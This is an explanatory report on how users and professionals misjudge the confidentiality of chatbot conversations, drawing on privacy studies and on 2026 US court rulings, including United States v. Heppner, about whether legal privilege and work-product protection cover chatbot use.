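A woman in the study said her therapists had always given her documents to sign that promised confidentiality. She had signed nothing like that for ChatGPT, but assumed the terms she had clicked to accept included the same promise.

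Her experience of therapy misled her because confidentiality rules usually depend on who is listening. A therapist must keep a client's panic attacks confidential, while a hairdresser who hears about them generally does not have to. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a review of earlier research, explains that health confidentiality laws cover physicians and hospitals but not chatbots. Another of the Duke interviewees expected Google's Gemini to follow the same laws as a counsellor because the information was just as sensitive. People who reasonably think the law should work that way can easily assume that it already does.

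Some users doubt that their chats are confidential. In *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), a study of Reddit posts, one person pointed out that therapists must follow confidentiality rules, while ChatGPT offers no clear assurance of confidentiality.

The woman also mistakenly thought that clicking "agree" had protected her. A user who clicks it accepts the company's terms, which promise far less than a therapist does. People made this mistake before chatbots existed. Kwesi and colleagues cite surveys by Joseph Turow in which 75% of people wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy would not share their information with other companies. The term "privacy policy" sounds like a promise, and people who never open the document see only its title.

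Professionals could make a similar mistake because they do have a duty of confidentiality. A therapist who thinks about that duty all day may come to feel that it covers everything on their screen. But the duty binds the therapist, not a chatbot company that receives the text through a personal account. Courts have begun to answer the separate question of whether legal privilege survives such a conversation.

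People may also be less careful because they think protecting their data is someone else's job. Eleven of the 21 said the companies were mainly responsible for protecting users' data, four said the government and six said users themselves. Those who relied on companies or the government tended to share more freely. An employee might similarly assume that the IT department would have blocked ChatGPT if it were unsafe.

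### Sympathetic replies

Kwesi and colleagues also argue that people mistook the chatbot's humanlike empathy for humanlike accountability. The two usually go together in a therapist, who can lose their licence for repeating what a client tells them. A chatbot can write equally sympathetic sentences, but it has no professional licence.

The interviews support this explanation less well than the others. Participants called the chatbot "personalized" and nonjudgmental, but several trusted it because it was unlike a person. One young woman felt safer telling ChatGPT about traumatic experiences because it "isn't an actual person" and would not judge her. An older woman liked that it had none of the personal baggage that her therapists had brought into sessions. These participants may have assumed that nobody could see their chats, and they might have felt differently if they had pictured a member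 of staff reading them.

Humanlike chatbots can also draw out information more directly, by asking questions. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a man who told a chatbot that he missed his dead brother. It asked him to say more, and he shared many of his memories. A social worker who wants help with a care plan might similarly be asked about the child's age, school and diagnosis, and answer each question as they would for a colleague. The chatbot company could then have most of the file, although the worker never decided to hand it over.

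### "My life is nothing special"

One man in the Duke study had talked to a chatbot about his weight because he did not want to burden his wife with it. He assumed the company stored the conversation but thought anyone who went looking would be disappointed, because "my life is nothing special". He may well be right about criminals, who have little use for information about a stranger's diet, but his argument is weaker for people who know him.

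The same man worried about hackers mainly if they could get at a credit card or find out about his children's school. Another participant felt reassured that there was no financial information in his chats. Kwesi and colleagues call this "intangible vulnerability". People recognise that emotional details are personal, but they struggle to imagine how anyone could use them to cause harm. A fraudulent purchase made with a stolen card number is much easier to picture than a job lost because of a description of a panic attack. Thirteen of the 21 participants, however, did worry about employers, insurers or other outsiders getting hold of their chats.

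Both ways of thinking are more dangerous in casework. A support worker may be right that nobody is interested in the worker's own life, but a violent ex-husband is very interested in the client's. A worker who looks mainly for financial details might delete a mother's bank account number from a case note but leave in "She has started drinking again and hasn't told the court," which could do her far more damage in a custody dispute.

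Ten of the 21 participants did take some precautions, mostly by hiding details. One woman asked the chatbot to write as if she were a character in a book. People who did this felt much more comfortable sharing their emotions. Kwesi and colleagues suspect that some of them still revealed enough to make themselves vulnerable.

### What people thought ChatGPT was doing in 2023

Some of these beliefs rest on mistaken ideas about how chatbots work. In July and August 2023, Zhang and colleagues asked 19 chatbot users to draw what happened to their messages after they sent them. Four drew a message going into a box and an answer coming out, almost as if by magic. Eight thought the chatbot searched the internet or a database. Six, all with technical backgrounds, described a trained model that produced the answer word by word.

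The researchers also asked participants how they thought companies used people's messages to improve the chatbot. Eight thought their messages served only to show whether an answer had been good, so they found memorisation hard to imagine. One woman could not see how a postcode she had typed could affect later answers. Ten understood that their messages could become training material, but two of those thought the training changed only their own copy of the chatbot. Fourteen of the 19 had never heard that they could opt out.

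Three people had raised the risk of memorisation themselves, and the researchers explained it to the other 16. Only four of the 16 became more concerned, and three said they might change what they shared. Most of the rest either said they had not typed in anything sensitive or found the danger too abstract.

### Privacy controls that people misread

Some of the confusion persists. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), Kwesi, Cao and colleagues surveyed 354 US adults who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least monthly. The researchers had identified nine kinds of privacy and security controls in 87 chatbot apps. Each participant read descriptions of four of these controls and rated how each would affect their willingness to use a chatbot and how protected they would feel.

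The table compares some of the controls with the option to delete a conversation. A figure of 0.25 means the odds of a higher rating were a quarter of those for deletion.

| Control | What it does | Willingness to use | Sense of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a conversation | Removes a chosen chat from the account history | 1 | 1 |
| Multifactor authentication | Requires a code or fingerprint as well as a password | 0.40 | 1.05 |
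| Memory switch | Stops the chatbot from recalling earlier chats | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Training opt-out | Keeps chats from training the model | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Local-only processing | Runs the model on the user's own device | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Local-only processing can keep the text from reaching the company, yet it ranked last of the nine controls on willingness. Comments from thirty-three people showed confusion about it. One thought it let them continue a conversation on another device, and another thought it made the chatbot faster. Some who understood it feared that a chatbot cut off from the cloud would be less capable, a fair worry because phones and laptops cannot run the largest models.

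The training opt-out scored lowest on protection. Some people did not know whether training would change only their own chatbot or everyone's, an uncertainty Zhang and colleagues also found in 2023. Others did not realise that the company might train on their chats until they read about the opt-out, and then they doubted that it would work. However, the scores only compare the opt-out with deletion, so it may still have made people feel safer than having no control at all.

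The general public is probably more confused than these results suggest. After each description, participants had to pick the correct definition of the control, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed at least two of these four checks.

People preferred deletion to a control that can keep the company from receiving their text, perhaps because several were worried about someone with access to their phone, such as a "snoopy spouse" or relatives going through it after their death. Deletion does hide a chat from these people, but by then the company has already received the text. Reddit users in *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* also turned to ChatGPT to keep their troubles from people they knew.

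A professional may call a chat "private" and mean only that coworkers cannot see it. If a social worker uses a personal ChatGPT account, colleagues and managers may be unable to open it, but the client's information has still gone to OpenAI.

### Doubt, resignation and the wish for help

Many users do not believe that their chats are confidential. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. Of these, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and the group considered them more sensitive than emails or social media posts. On average, they doubted that their own chats would stay private. Even so, 47% said they discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% discussed their finances and 13% sought legal guidance.

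If 82% considered chats sensitive and 47% discussed health, at least 29% did both. Some of them may have asked only harmless questions, such as how much protein lentils contain, so the figure does not show that 29% shared something they would hate to see published. But it is hard to attribute all of this behaviour to a mistaken belief in confidentiality. What people say about privacy can be a poor guide to what they share, as Flemings and Annavaram (2026) also found in *PrivacySim*, using data from five earlier studies.

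Some users have given up on protecting their information. Five of the 21 people in the Duke interviews thought precautions were pointless, and one man said he might as well "jump on the bandwagon". In the later survey, 59 of the 354 participants, about 17%, felt that no control could really protect them. One compared chatbots with Facebook, where users can delete their accounts but cannot make the company delete its copy. This pessimism has some basis, since even the city of Eindhoven could not verify a deletion.

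Users may also be resigned to sharing information because they think it is already out. Nine of the 19 people in the 2023 interviews justified sharing personal details partly by saying that social media companies, governments or others already had them. This is often true of a person's own name and home town, but much less likely to be true of the date a woman plans to leave her husband, which perhaps four people know.

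Other users understand the risk and accept it. Seven of the Duke interviewees acknowledged that sharing could harm them later but put immediate relief first. One was a college student who wanted a counsellor but could not afford one. In 2023, a man who used ChatGPT every day described giving up some privacy for its benefits as "a fair game". Zhang and colleagues objected that the trade was hardly fair because many users misunderstood how the system worked and did not know they could opt out of training.

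One person can have several of these attitudes at once. Kwesi and colleagues' counts for the 11 Duke interviewees who took no precautions add up to 17: five were resigned, seven put relief first and five hoped their data would help improve AI for others.

### Three workers and one warning

Employers need to know which attitude their workers have because each needs a different remedy. Suppose three support workers, Amira, Tom and Joan, are about to paste a client's safety plan into their personal ChatGPT accounts when this message appears: "OpenAI will store this text, and its staff may read it."

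A warning that chats are not confidential may stop a professional who thought they were. Another may click past it because he assumes that everything leaks sooner or later. A third may already know the risk but click past the warning because she has four reports due by five o'clock.

Further training on data storage would do little for Tom or Joan. Tom needs a reason to think his choice matters. His manager could point out that the client's plan is not yet online anywhere, and that the employer's chatbot account has different terms. Joan needs another way to finish the reports, such as a later deadline or an approved tool that works nearly as well as ChatGPT. If the tool is much worse, she will probably go back to ChatGPT on the next busy afternoon.

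The European survey of people who used ChatGPT at work also gives reason to doubt that knowledge alone will change behaviour. Among people whose employers had no AI policy, or who knew of none, Nirschl and colleagues found that those who knew more about ChatGPT's data handling used it slightly more often. Frequent users may have had more chance to learn, and they are not necessarily careless. Still, employers should not expect better-informed staff to use ChatGPT less.

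### When someone else bears the risk

The students and office workers in these studies were mostly deciding whether to risk their own privacy to get help. A professional who pastes in a case note saves time, but the client bears most of the risk.

Invented figures can show how this changes the decision. Suppose that using ChatGPT on a case note saves a worker $40 worth of time. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the note reaches someone who will harm the client, and the harm would be equivalent to losing $500,000, so the client's expected cost is $500. The worker has a 1% chance of getting caught and losing $2,000, so the worker's own expected cost is $20.

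A worker who considers only themselves comes out $20 ahead by pasting in the note, so they do it. If we count the client as well, the same action has an expected loss of $480. If the chance of harm to the client were 1 in 100,000, the client's expected cost would be only $5, and the two of them together would come out $15 ahead. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. But the self-interested worker gains $20 in both cases, so they would paste in the note whether the risk was reasonable or terrible.

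Most social workers and therapists care about their clients and would not reason so coldly. Clients can also benefit from a clearer letter or a worker with more time to see them. However, the Duke interviewees who accepted a risk in return for relief were choosing for themselves. A client who does not know about the chatbot cannot make that choice, however well-meaning the worker is.

Clients might well want to be asked before a professional puts their information into a chatbot. Tran and colleagues gave each of their 300 participants 30 short scenarios in which someone shared the participant's ChatGPT conversations with an outside organisation. Participants found the sharing more acceptable if they had given informed consent, or if someone had anonymised the chats or removed personal details. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital or a big technology company.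 Participants were judging the use of their own chats, so applying the result to clients is a guess. If clients feel the same way, telling them that OpenAI is reputable will not reassure them much.

Seven of the 19 people whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed talked about sharing other people's information, and their attitudes differed. Four were more cautious with it than with their own, and two of them said that sharing it was not their decision to make. The other three were less concerned. One of these three did not object to sharing research data that included people's full names and personal experiences, because her purpose was not commercial, but she was uncomfortable with the idea of someone else sharing hers. Seven people are too few to show which attitude is more common.

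The same researchers read 200 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared through a browser extension. One user, apparently a lawyer, pasted in client information to get help with a court opening statement. Another asked about the risk of a drug for a patient with a particular diagnosis. A third replaced every name in a set of patient messages with a placeholder before asking for an analysis. The researchers picked conversations likely to contain personal details, so the sample cannot show how often professionals do any of this.

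### What professionals have told researchers

Few researchers have asked professionals directly what they think happens to case information in a chatbot. The European survey comes closest, although only 14 of its 224 participants worked in healthcare or pharmaceuticals. Nirschl and colleagues asked participants whether each of 11 statements about how ChatGPT handled data was true. On average, participants got 36% right. They could also answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong, so the average could fall below the score of about half expected from guessing "true" or "false" every time.

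The same scoring affects the survey's most striking result. Nirschl and colleagues report that 90% of participants wrongly believed personal information would be anonymised. That figure may include people who answered "unsure", so the share who held this belief could be much lower. Even a lower figure would be worrying, because a worker who thinks OpenAI removes names has little reason to remove them first.

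People whose employers had a policy knew only a little more, getting 39% of the statements right compared with 34% for the others. Of the 103 people with a policy, 47 said it required them to remove or disguise identifying details, but only 12 said they needed training before they could use ChatGPT. Many employers were apparently asking staff to remove or disguise information without first teaching them how.

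*Generative AI Adoption in Psychotherapy Practice Among Mental Health Professionals* (2026), by Blease, Hagström and colleagues, reports a survey of 766 mental health professionals in 30 countries, conducted between January and March 2026. Of the respondents, 418 (54.6%) had deliberately used generative AI in their psychotherapy work at least once, and 85% of those users had tried ChatGPT. Among the users, 128 had used AI to write session notes, and 72 had used it to review or summarise earlier notes about clients. Only 18% of all respondents had received any training on AI in the previous year.

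Professionals can't easily use an AI tool to summarise a client's notes without giving it some information about the client. But the researchers did not ask whether people had entered identifiable information, what kind of account they had used or whether their employer had approved it. Some respondents may have removed the names or used a product built for clinics. Just over half of the respondents were in Germany. All were volunteers, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

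Many of these therapists did not take confidentiality for granted. In *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* (2026), Blease, Hagström and colleagues analysed comments that 354 of the respondents added to the survey. Confidentiality and data protection were the practical concerns they mentioned most often, and some openly distrusted technology companies. Several had limited or stopped their use of tools that record sessions and write the notes. About 53% of those who commented had used AI in their work, close to the figure for the other respondents, so the comments did not come mainly from people who avoided it.

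By contrast, none of the comments from family doctors in *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, an earlier UK survey, mentioned privacy. The doctors may have been less worried about it, or thinking about other things when they filled in the form. Psychotherapists also have more reason to think about confidentiality, since their work depends on clients telling them things they tell nobody else.

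Professionals trained in confidentiality can still be careless with a convenient app. *The use of communication applications in orthopaedics*, a review of research on messaging apps such as WhatsApp, describes a study in which 28% of clinicians' messages contained identifiable data and 65% of the clinicians surveyed were unaware of the data policies. They rated WhatsApp 9.1 out of 10 for usefulness, though a group chat with colleagues differs from a chatbot.

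There seems to be even less evidence on social workers, lawyers and journalists. Some social workers took part in the psychotherapy survey, but the researchers did not report their answers separately. The Victorian child protection worker gave only a partial account of one person's thinking. The worker claimed to have removed the names, but the regulator did not believe this. A survey of therapists or social workers could fill much of the gap by asking each respondent what they last typed about a client, which account they used and who they thought could read it.

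## United States v. Heppner and legal privilege

In February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that prosecutors could read roughly 31 documents that Bradley Heppner, a former finance executive facing fraud charges, had produced with the consumer version of Claude. Heppner had used the chatbot to work on his defence, and his lawyers argued that legal privilege covered the results. Rakoff disagreed, partly because of Anthropic's privacy policy. Heppner was a client using a chatbot on his own initiative. The law works differently for a lawyer who enters a client's file into a chatbot, and the lawyer also has professional duties that Heppner did not.

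### Privilege and work product

Legal privilege keeps certain communications, chiefly those between client and lawyer, out of evidence. In the United States, attorney-client privilege has three elements. The communication must be between a client and a lawyer, they must intend to keep it confidential and actually do so, and its purpose must be to get or give legal advice.

Suppose a café owner's former business partner is suing her. She emails her lawyer: "I sold the van in March without telling him. Did that break our agreement?" The partner cannot demand the email, but he can still ask her in court whether she sold the van, because the privilege covers what she told her lawyer, not the underlying facts. If she forwards the email to a friend, she will probably lose the privilege, which lawyers call waiving it.

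A separate protection, called work product, covers material prepared for a lawsuit, such as a lawyer's notes on which witnesses to call. It keeps each side from exploiting the other's preparation. An opponent can sometimes overcome it by showing a substantial need for the material and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere. But it is harder to waive than privilege. Several courts hold that people lose it only if they give the material to their opponent or make it likely that the opponent will get it, so showing trial notes to a friend usually doesn't waive the protection.

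Courts differ on who must have prepared the material. The rule for federal civil cases covers documents a party prepares, with or without a lawyer. In criminal cases, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind Rakoff, has described the protection as covering material prepared by a lawyer or at a lawyer's request. This difference explains much of the apparent conflict between the chatbot rulings.

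### How the government got the documents

Heppner chaired GWG Holdings, a company that sold bonds largely to small investors and retirees. Prosecutors accused him of defrauding the company of more than $150 million. In 2025, he received a grand jury subpoena and learned he was the target of the investigation. He then used Claude to write reports on what the government might charge and how he might answer. He already had lawyers, but they had not asked him to do this. They later said that he had typed things they had told him into Claude and had given them the reports afterwards.

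A prompt can easily reveal a lawyer's advice in this way. The café owner might type, "My lawyer thinks the van is our weak point. How should I explain it?" In the first sentence, she discloses her lawyer's opinion to the chatbot company.

FBI agents searched Heppner's home under a warrant when he was arrested in early November 2025, and took papers and electronic devices. His lawyers told prosecutors that the material included the Claude documents and claimed privilege over them. Prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until the judge ruled on the claim.

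Heppner had disclosed the information to Anthropic by sending the prompts, but the government seized it from copies in his own possession, without Anthropic's involvement. Turning off training or deleting the chats from his Claude account would not have removed those copies.

Prosecutors asked for a ruling on 6 February, and Judge Rakoff gave it at a hearing four days later. According to Law360's *AI Docs Sent By Exec To Attys Not Privileged, Judge Says*, defence lawyer Benjamin O'Neil warned at the hearing that using the documents at trial could make his own law firm a witness, because they contained what the firm had told Heppner.

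### Rakoff's opinion, element by element

Rakoff (2026) published his reasons in *United States v. Heppner* on 17 February. He believed no American court had decided the question before, and found that the documents lacked "at least two, if not all three" elements of attorney-client privilege.

The first missing element was a lawyer. Heppner had been communicating with Claude, which is not a lawyer, and Rakoff wrote that this alone defeated the claim. He rejected some commentators' comparison between typing into a chatbot and writing in an online word processor, because using a word processor does not make a document privileged either. Quoting an article by Ira Robbins, he added that every recognised privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes the client duties and can face discipline.

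The second was confidentiality. Rakoff relied on Anthropic's privacy policy of 19 February 2025. By his account, Anthropic told users in the policy that it collected what they typed and what Claude replied, used this to train Claude, and could pass personal data to third parties, including government regulators. It could also disclose data in connection with disputes or litigation without a subpoena. Rakoff concluded that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality.

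Under this reasoning, the Claude documents differ from notes a client writes for a meeting with a lawyer, which can be privileged. Heppner's lawyers argued that he had prepared the documents in order to talk to them. But in Rakoff's view, he had first shared the equivalent of his notes with a third party.

Rakoff found the third element, the purpose of getting legal advice, a closer call. He wrote that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it "might arguably" have worked like a professional who helps a lawyer, such as an accountant the lawyer hires to explain a client's books. Under *Kovel*, a 1961 decision, US law can extend privilege to such helpers. Because Heppner had acted on his own, Rakoff asked instead whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude itself. Prosecutors had asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, and it had replied that it was not a lawyer and recommended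 consulting one.

That disclaimer is weak evidence of what Heppner wanted. People ask chatbots for legal advice despite such disclaimers, and a defendant who asks for a defence strategy plainly wants something close to legal advice. This made little difference to the result because the privilege claim had already failed on the first element.

Giving the documents to the lawyers later did not make them privileged, because a document that is not privileged in the client's hands does not become so when a lawyer receives it.

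In a footnote, Rakoff wrote that even if the advice Heppner received from his lawyers had been privileged, he gave up the privilege when he typed it into Claude, as he would have by telling any other outsider. This may be the most worrying part of the opinion for clients, because it means they can lose protection that already existed, while the other findings only denied protection to new documents.

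The work-product claim failed because the lawyers had neither written the documents nor asked for them. They conceded that the documents had affected their strategy but did not reflect their strategy at the time Heppner wrote them. The lawyers also cited a federal rule that lets defendants withhold certain defence papers when exchanging evidence with prosecutors before trial. Rakoff found the rule irrelevant because agents had seized Heppner's documents under a warrant.

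### What the ruling left open

Shaw (2026), in a commentary also titled *United States v. Heppner*, stresses that the decision does not hold that using generative AI always waives protection. She lists several questions that remain:

- whether material that a lawyer prepares with AI has protection
- whether a non-public tool would change the analysis
- whether another company's privacy policy would lead to a different answer on confidentiality
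- whether a client who uses AI at a lawyer's direction can claim either protection

The National Law Review considers the most important unresolved case to be a combination of these, in which a client with a lawyer uses an organisational account because the lawyer told them to. Rakoff's remark about *Kovel* is encouraging for that client, but "might arguably" is well short of a holding. The footnote also does not discuss whether the waiver extends to the lawyers' own records of the same advice.

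It is also unclear which terms Heppner had accepted. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026), by three lawyers at Milbank, reports that prosecutors quoted Anthropic's consumer policy without documents showing that it governed his account. The judge ruled before the defence could file a written reply. Anthropic changed its training terms for consumers in autumn 2025, but the opinion does not specify when the chats took place or whether Anthropic could train on them. These problems weaken the finding on confidentiality, though they do not change the fact that Claude is not a lawyer.

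### The comparison with email and human helpers

That finding has attracted the most criticism. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, published by the legal website Lawfare, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) agree that the documents were not privileged. But they think Rakoff should have stopped after finding that Claude was not a lawyer and that Heppner had acted without his lawyers' direction.

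Curl and Kshirsagar mainly compare AI chatbots to cloud storage. Law firms and clients keep privileged documents on services such as Google Workspace and Microsoft 365, whose terms, they argue, resemble Anthropic's. Courts do not normally treat this as a waiver if the provider takes reasonable steps to keep the material confidential. If a broadly worded privacy policy could end confidentiality, a client might lose privilege by drafting a letter to a lawyer in an online document. They would instead ask what the client did and why, including whether the client prepared the material for a lawyer and took reasonable care to protect it.

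They cite a 2024 Second Circuit ruling that Google's terms of service had not ended a defendant's reasonable expectation of privacy in his emails. The ruling helps them only indirectly, since it concerned privacy against the government rather than privilege, but it shows that Rakoff's own appeals court did not treat a company's terms as decisive.

Curl and Kshirsagar also argue that the opinion is inconsistent, because Rakoff treats Claude as mere software when he denies that it can be a lawyer, but as a listener when he decides that Heppner shared secrets with it. This objection is less serious than it looks, because the opinion could have reached the same result by treating Anthropic alone as the third party. Anthropic is a company with employees, a legal department and stored copies of chats. But this reply doesn't answer the cloud comparison, since Google and Microsoft are companies too.

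Curl and Kshirsagar are also concerned about cost. A client who pays a human translator or accountant to help them communicate with a lawyer keeps the privilege. They put the price of legal translation at $0.20 to $0.40 per word, so a 10,000-word file would cost $2,000 to $4,000. A chatbot can translate it for very little, but on Rakoff's reasoning about privacy policies, a client who uses one may give up confidentiality. Rakoff did not decide such a case. Someone who translates a letter to their lawyer is communicating with a lawyer, so the first objection to Heppner's claim would not apply, and the outcome could depend entirely on the disputed finding about confidentiality.

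Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, whose company makes AI for courts, attacked the ruling more broadly in the Sedona Conference Journal in April 2026. They argue that sharing information should waive privilege only if it creates the risks the waiver rule exists to prevent, which are that the recipient might testify, hand over records under compulsion or choose to reveal the secret. They say Claude cannot do any of these things.

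In *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026) defend Rakoff against that article. They concede that cloud services have similar terms, but argue that training adds a risk that ordinary storage does not. A later model might memorise an unusual combination of names and events from one user's chat and reproduce it for another. They accept that the risk may be tiny, but doubt it is zero.

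Requiring zero risk of disclosure seems too strict, since a client can keep privilege even if a letter to a lawyer goes to the wrong address. The training argument also requires that Anthropic could train on Heppner's chats, which nobody established. A better answer to McCormack and Klapper is that Anthropic keeps records. Even if Claude cannot testify, a court can order the company to hand over stored conversations, and its terms let it disclose some voluntarily. A consumer chat therefore carries two of the three risks in McCormack and Klapper's test.

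Email providers can also receive court orders, but the US Stored Communications Act limits what parties to civil lawsuits can get from email and storage companies, and requires the government to obtain a warrant or court order. The Milbank lawyers in Bloomberg Government think consumer chatbots probably fall outside the act. If they are right, clients have less protection in a chatbot than in email, even if the privacy policies look similar.

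Langan and colleagues have a stronger case on work product. Critics say Rakoff should have protected material Heppner prepared for himself, as another judge in the same district had done for a litigant in *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021). But the Second Circuit had used the narrower wording about lawyers for more than 20 years, and a trial judge has to follow it. This supports the result for Heppner's documents but doesn't settle any question about privacy policies.

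### Warner v. Gilbarco

On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his ruling, a judge in Michigan protected another person's chatbot use from disclosure. Sohyon Warner was representing herself in an employment discrimination lawsuit against Gilbarco and its parent company. The companies demanded everything concerning her use of AI tools in the lawsuit, including her prompts and ChatGPT's answers.

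Warner objected that she had used ChatGPT only to help draft text. According to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*, she told the court that the companies "cannot discover what I think". In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc* (2026), Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan agreed with her and denied the companies' request for the material.

Patti held that work-product protection covered the material even if the companies could otherwise have asked for it. He also held that using ChatGPT had not waived that protection. Illinois Lawyer Now's *Point Counterpoint Does AI Use Waive Work Product Privilege* (2026) summarises the order as requiring disclosure to an adversary, or in a way likely to reach one, for a waiver. OpenAI was not Warner's adversary. Patti also wrote that AI programs "are tools, not persons". Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts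 Reach Different Outcomes on Whether AI-Generated Materials Warrant Work Product* quotes his warning that the opposite rule "would nullify work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment".

The results in *Warner* and *Heppner* are compatible. Warner claimed work product in a civil case, where the federal rule protects what a party prepares. She was also acting as her own lawyer, so her drafts contained her side's strategy. Heppner had lawyers, and his documents did not contain their strategy. His claim of attorney-client privilege failed because no lawyer was part of the conversation, but Warner did not need that privilege.

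Even the rulings on waiver conflict less than they seem to. The café owner can waive attorney-client privilege by showing a document to a friend and still keep work-product protection, because her friend is not her opponent in the case. Sending text to a chatbot company could likewise waive the privilege but not the work-product protection.

The judges' reasoning is harder to reconcile. Patti saw ChatGPT as a tool with administrators in the background, while Rakoff treated using Claude as sharing information with a third party. Rakoff also rejected *Shih*, a civil case, without saying that civil cases follow a different rule. If he meant his narrow view of work product to cover them too, a client like the café owner, who has a lawyer but writes her own trial notes with ChatGPT, could be denied work-product protection in his court but get it in another.

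### Later rulings and a possible appeal

Three more civil courts had sided with the chatbot user by early June 2026. In *Morgan v. V2X*, decided on 30 March, a federal court in Colorado protected the work of another self-represented employee. It accepted that chatbot companies collect users' data and may train on it, but held that people can still reasonably expect some privacy. It also thought the text was very unlikely to reach an opponent unless a court ordered disclosure.

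The next ruling, in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, involved a litigant with a lawyer. Judge Grant Dorfman, who heard the commercial dispute in the Texas Business Court, read the disputed ChatGPT conversations privately. On 3 June, he held that work-product protection could cover a non-lawyer's chats and that using ChatGPT had not waived it. Texas protects material prepared "by or for a party", according to *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026). The protection that Warner had can therefore also extend to people with lawyers, and it depends more on the wording of the local rule than on whether they are represented.

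A day later, a New York state court quashed a subpoena demanding a self-represented defendant's chats from OpenAI. In *Assini v Hayward*, Fischer (2026) adopted the reasoning in *Morgan*. She also warned the defendant that his use of AI had "not gone unnoticed" and referred him to the state's new court rule on AI.

| Ruling, 2026 | Who used the chatbot | Lawyer at the time? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
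| *Heppner*, federal court, New York, 10 February | Criminal defendant | Yes, but they did not direct the use | No privilege or work-product protection |
| *Warner*, federal court, Michigan, 10 February | Employee suing for discrimination | No | Work product protected |
| *Morgan*, federal court, Colorado, 30 March | Employee suing for discrimination | No | Work product protected, but the user had to name the tool |
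| *Tate*, Texas Business Court, 3 June | Company suing in a commercial dispute | Yes | Genuine work product protected; other pages handed over |
| *Assini*, state court, New York, 4 June | Defendant in a business dispute | No | Subpoena to OpenAI quashed |

Lee and colleagues call *Heppner* the outlier and write that all four civil decisions distinguish it on its facts. That cannot be true of *Warner*, which came out a week before Rakoff published his reasons. Foley's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) describes *Tate* as expressly splitting from the contrary federal ruling, which suggests real disagreement. The four civil rulings were also decided on work-product grounds, so the four-to-one count is weak evidence about attorney-client privilege. All five courts are trial courts, so none of the decisions binds judges elsewhere.

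The civil rulings do not protect everything a litigant types. The protective order in *Morgan* limits what each side may do with confidential documents received from the other. The court amended it to bar both sides from putting such documents into an AI tool unless the tool's provider has agreed by contract not to train on them or disclose them. In *Tate*, the litigant had to identify every document from the other side that it had shared with ChatGPT. The café owner may therefore be able to keep her own analysis from her former partner, but still get into trouble for pasting his confidential accounts into a consumer chatbot.

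Heppner went to trial in spring 2026, and in May a jury convicted him of securities fraud, wire fraud, conspiracy and making false statements to auditors. *Public Company CEO And Chairman Convicted Of Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes evidence of backdated documents and falsified minutes but does not mention the Claude reports. There is no sign that the chats caused the conviction.

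Heppner's sentencing, due on 21 October, did not go ahead, and the court set no new date. He had just replaced his lawyers and reportedly plans to appeal, according to Kelly (2026) in *GWG’s Heppner hires Puff Daddy’s attorneys as criminal sentencing looms*. An appeal could allow the Second Circuit to rule on chatbots and privilege. But if prosecutors made little or no use of the documents at trial, the judges may not need to decide the question.

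### When the user is the lawyer

Unlike Heppner, who risked his own secrets, a lawyer who pastes a client's file into a chatbot risks the client's. The lawyer also owes the client a duty of confidentiality, which is broader than privilege. Privilege governs what an opponent can use as evidence, while the duty of confidentiality covers nearly everything a lawyer learns through the work, including a client's address or illness, even if no lawsuit follows.

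The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules for lawyers, which states adapt into binding rules, and issues opinions on how to apply them. Its Formal Opinion 477R, from 2017, allows lawyers to send client information electronically if they take reasonable steps to protect it. Curl and Kshirsagar explain that these steps include checking technology suppliers and, where appropriate, discussing the risks with the client. Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies the same approach to generative AI.

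Opinion 512 requires the client's informed consent before a lawyer enters information about the case into a tool that learns from what users type and could reveal it to others. A standard line in the contract, such as "We may use AI in your matter", is not enough. The lawyer has to explain the particular risk, so they first need to learn how the tool handles data by reading its terms or asking someone who understands them.

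JD Supra's *Client Use of AI Creates Possibly Discoverable Information* (2026) quotes blunter state guidance, in which bar officials said that lawyers "must not input any confidential information of the client" into AI tools that lack adequate confidentiality and security. A consumer account that permits training would be hard to defend under that rule, and turning off training would remove only one of the objections.

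A lawyer might upload notes of a client interview to a consumer chatbot and ask it to list the points where the client's story changes. The notes record a conversation between client and lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, so they have two of the elements of privilege that Heppner lacked. The lawyer also prepared them, so they meet even the Second Circuit's narrow test for work product. The remaining problem is confidentiality, because a court that followed Rakoff's view of consumer terms could find that the upload had waived attorney-client privilege in the notes.

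The client would have a good reply, since the privilege belongs to the client, who may never have agreed to the upload. *Heppner* does not resolve this question because the client in that case entered the information himself. Work-product protection would be more likely to survive, at least in courts that find waiver only when material is disclosed to an opponent. Even if either argument succeeded, the lawyer could still have broken the duty of confidentiality.

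In an earlier case, *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a court ruled in 2024 that lawyers' ChatGPT testing was protected as work product. Authors suing OpenAI had filed examples of ChatGPT summarising their books. Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI then asked for all the prompts and outputs, including any that did not support the authors' claims. The case offers little guidance on a consumer account full of a client's medical records, because the prompts concerned published books and the opponent was the chatbot company itself.

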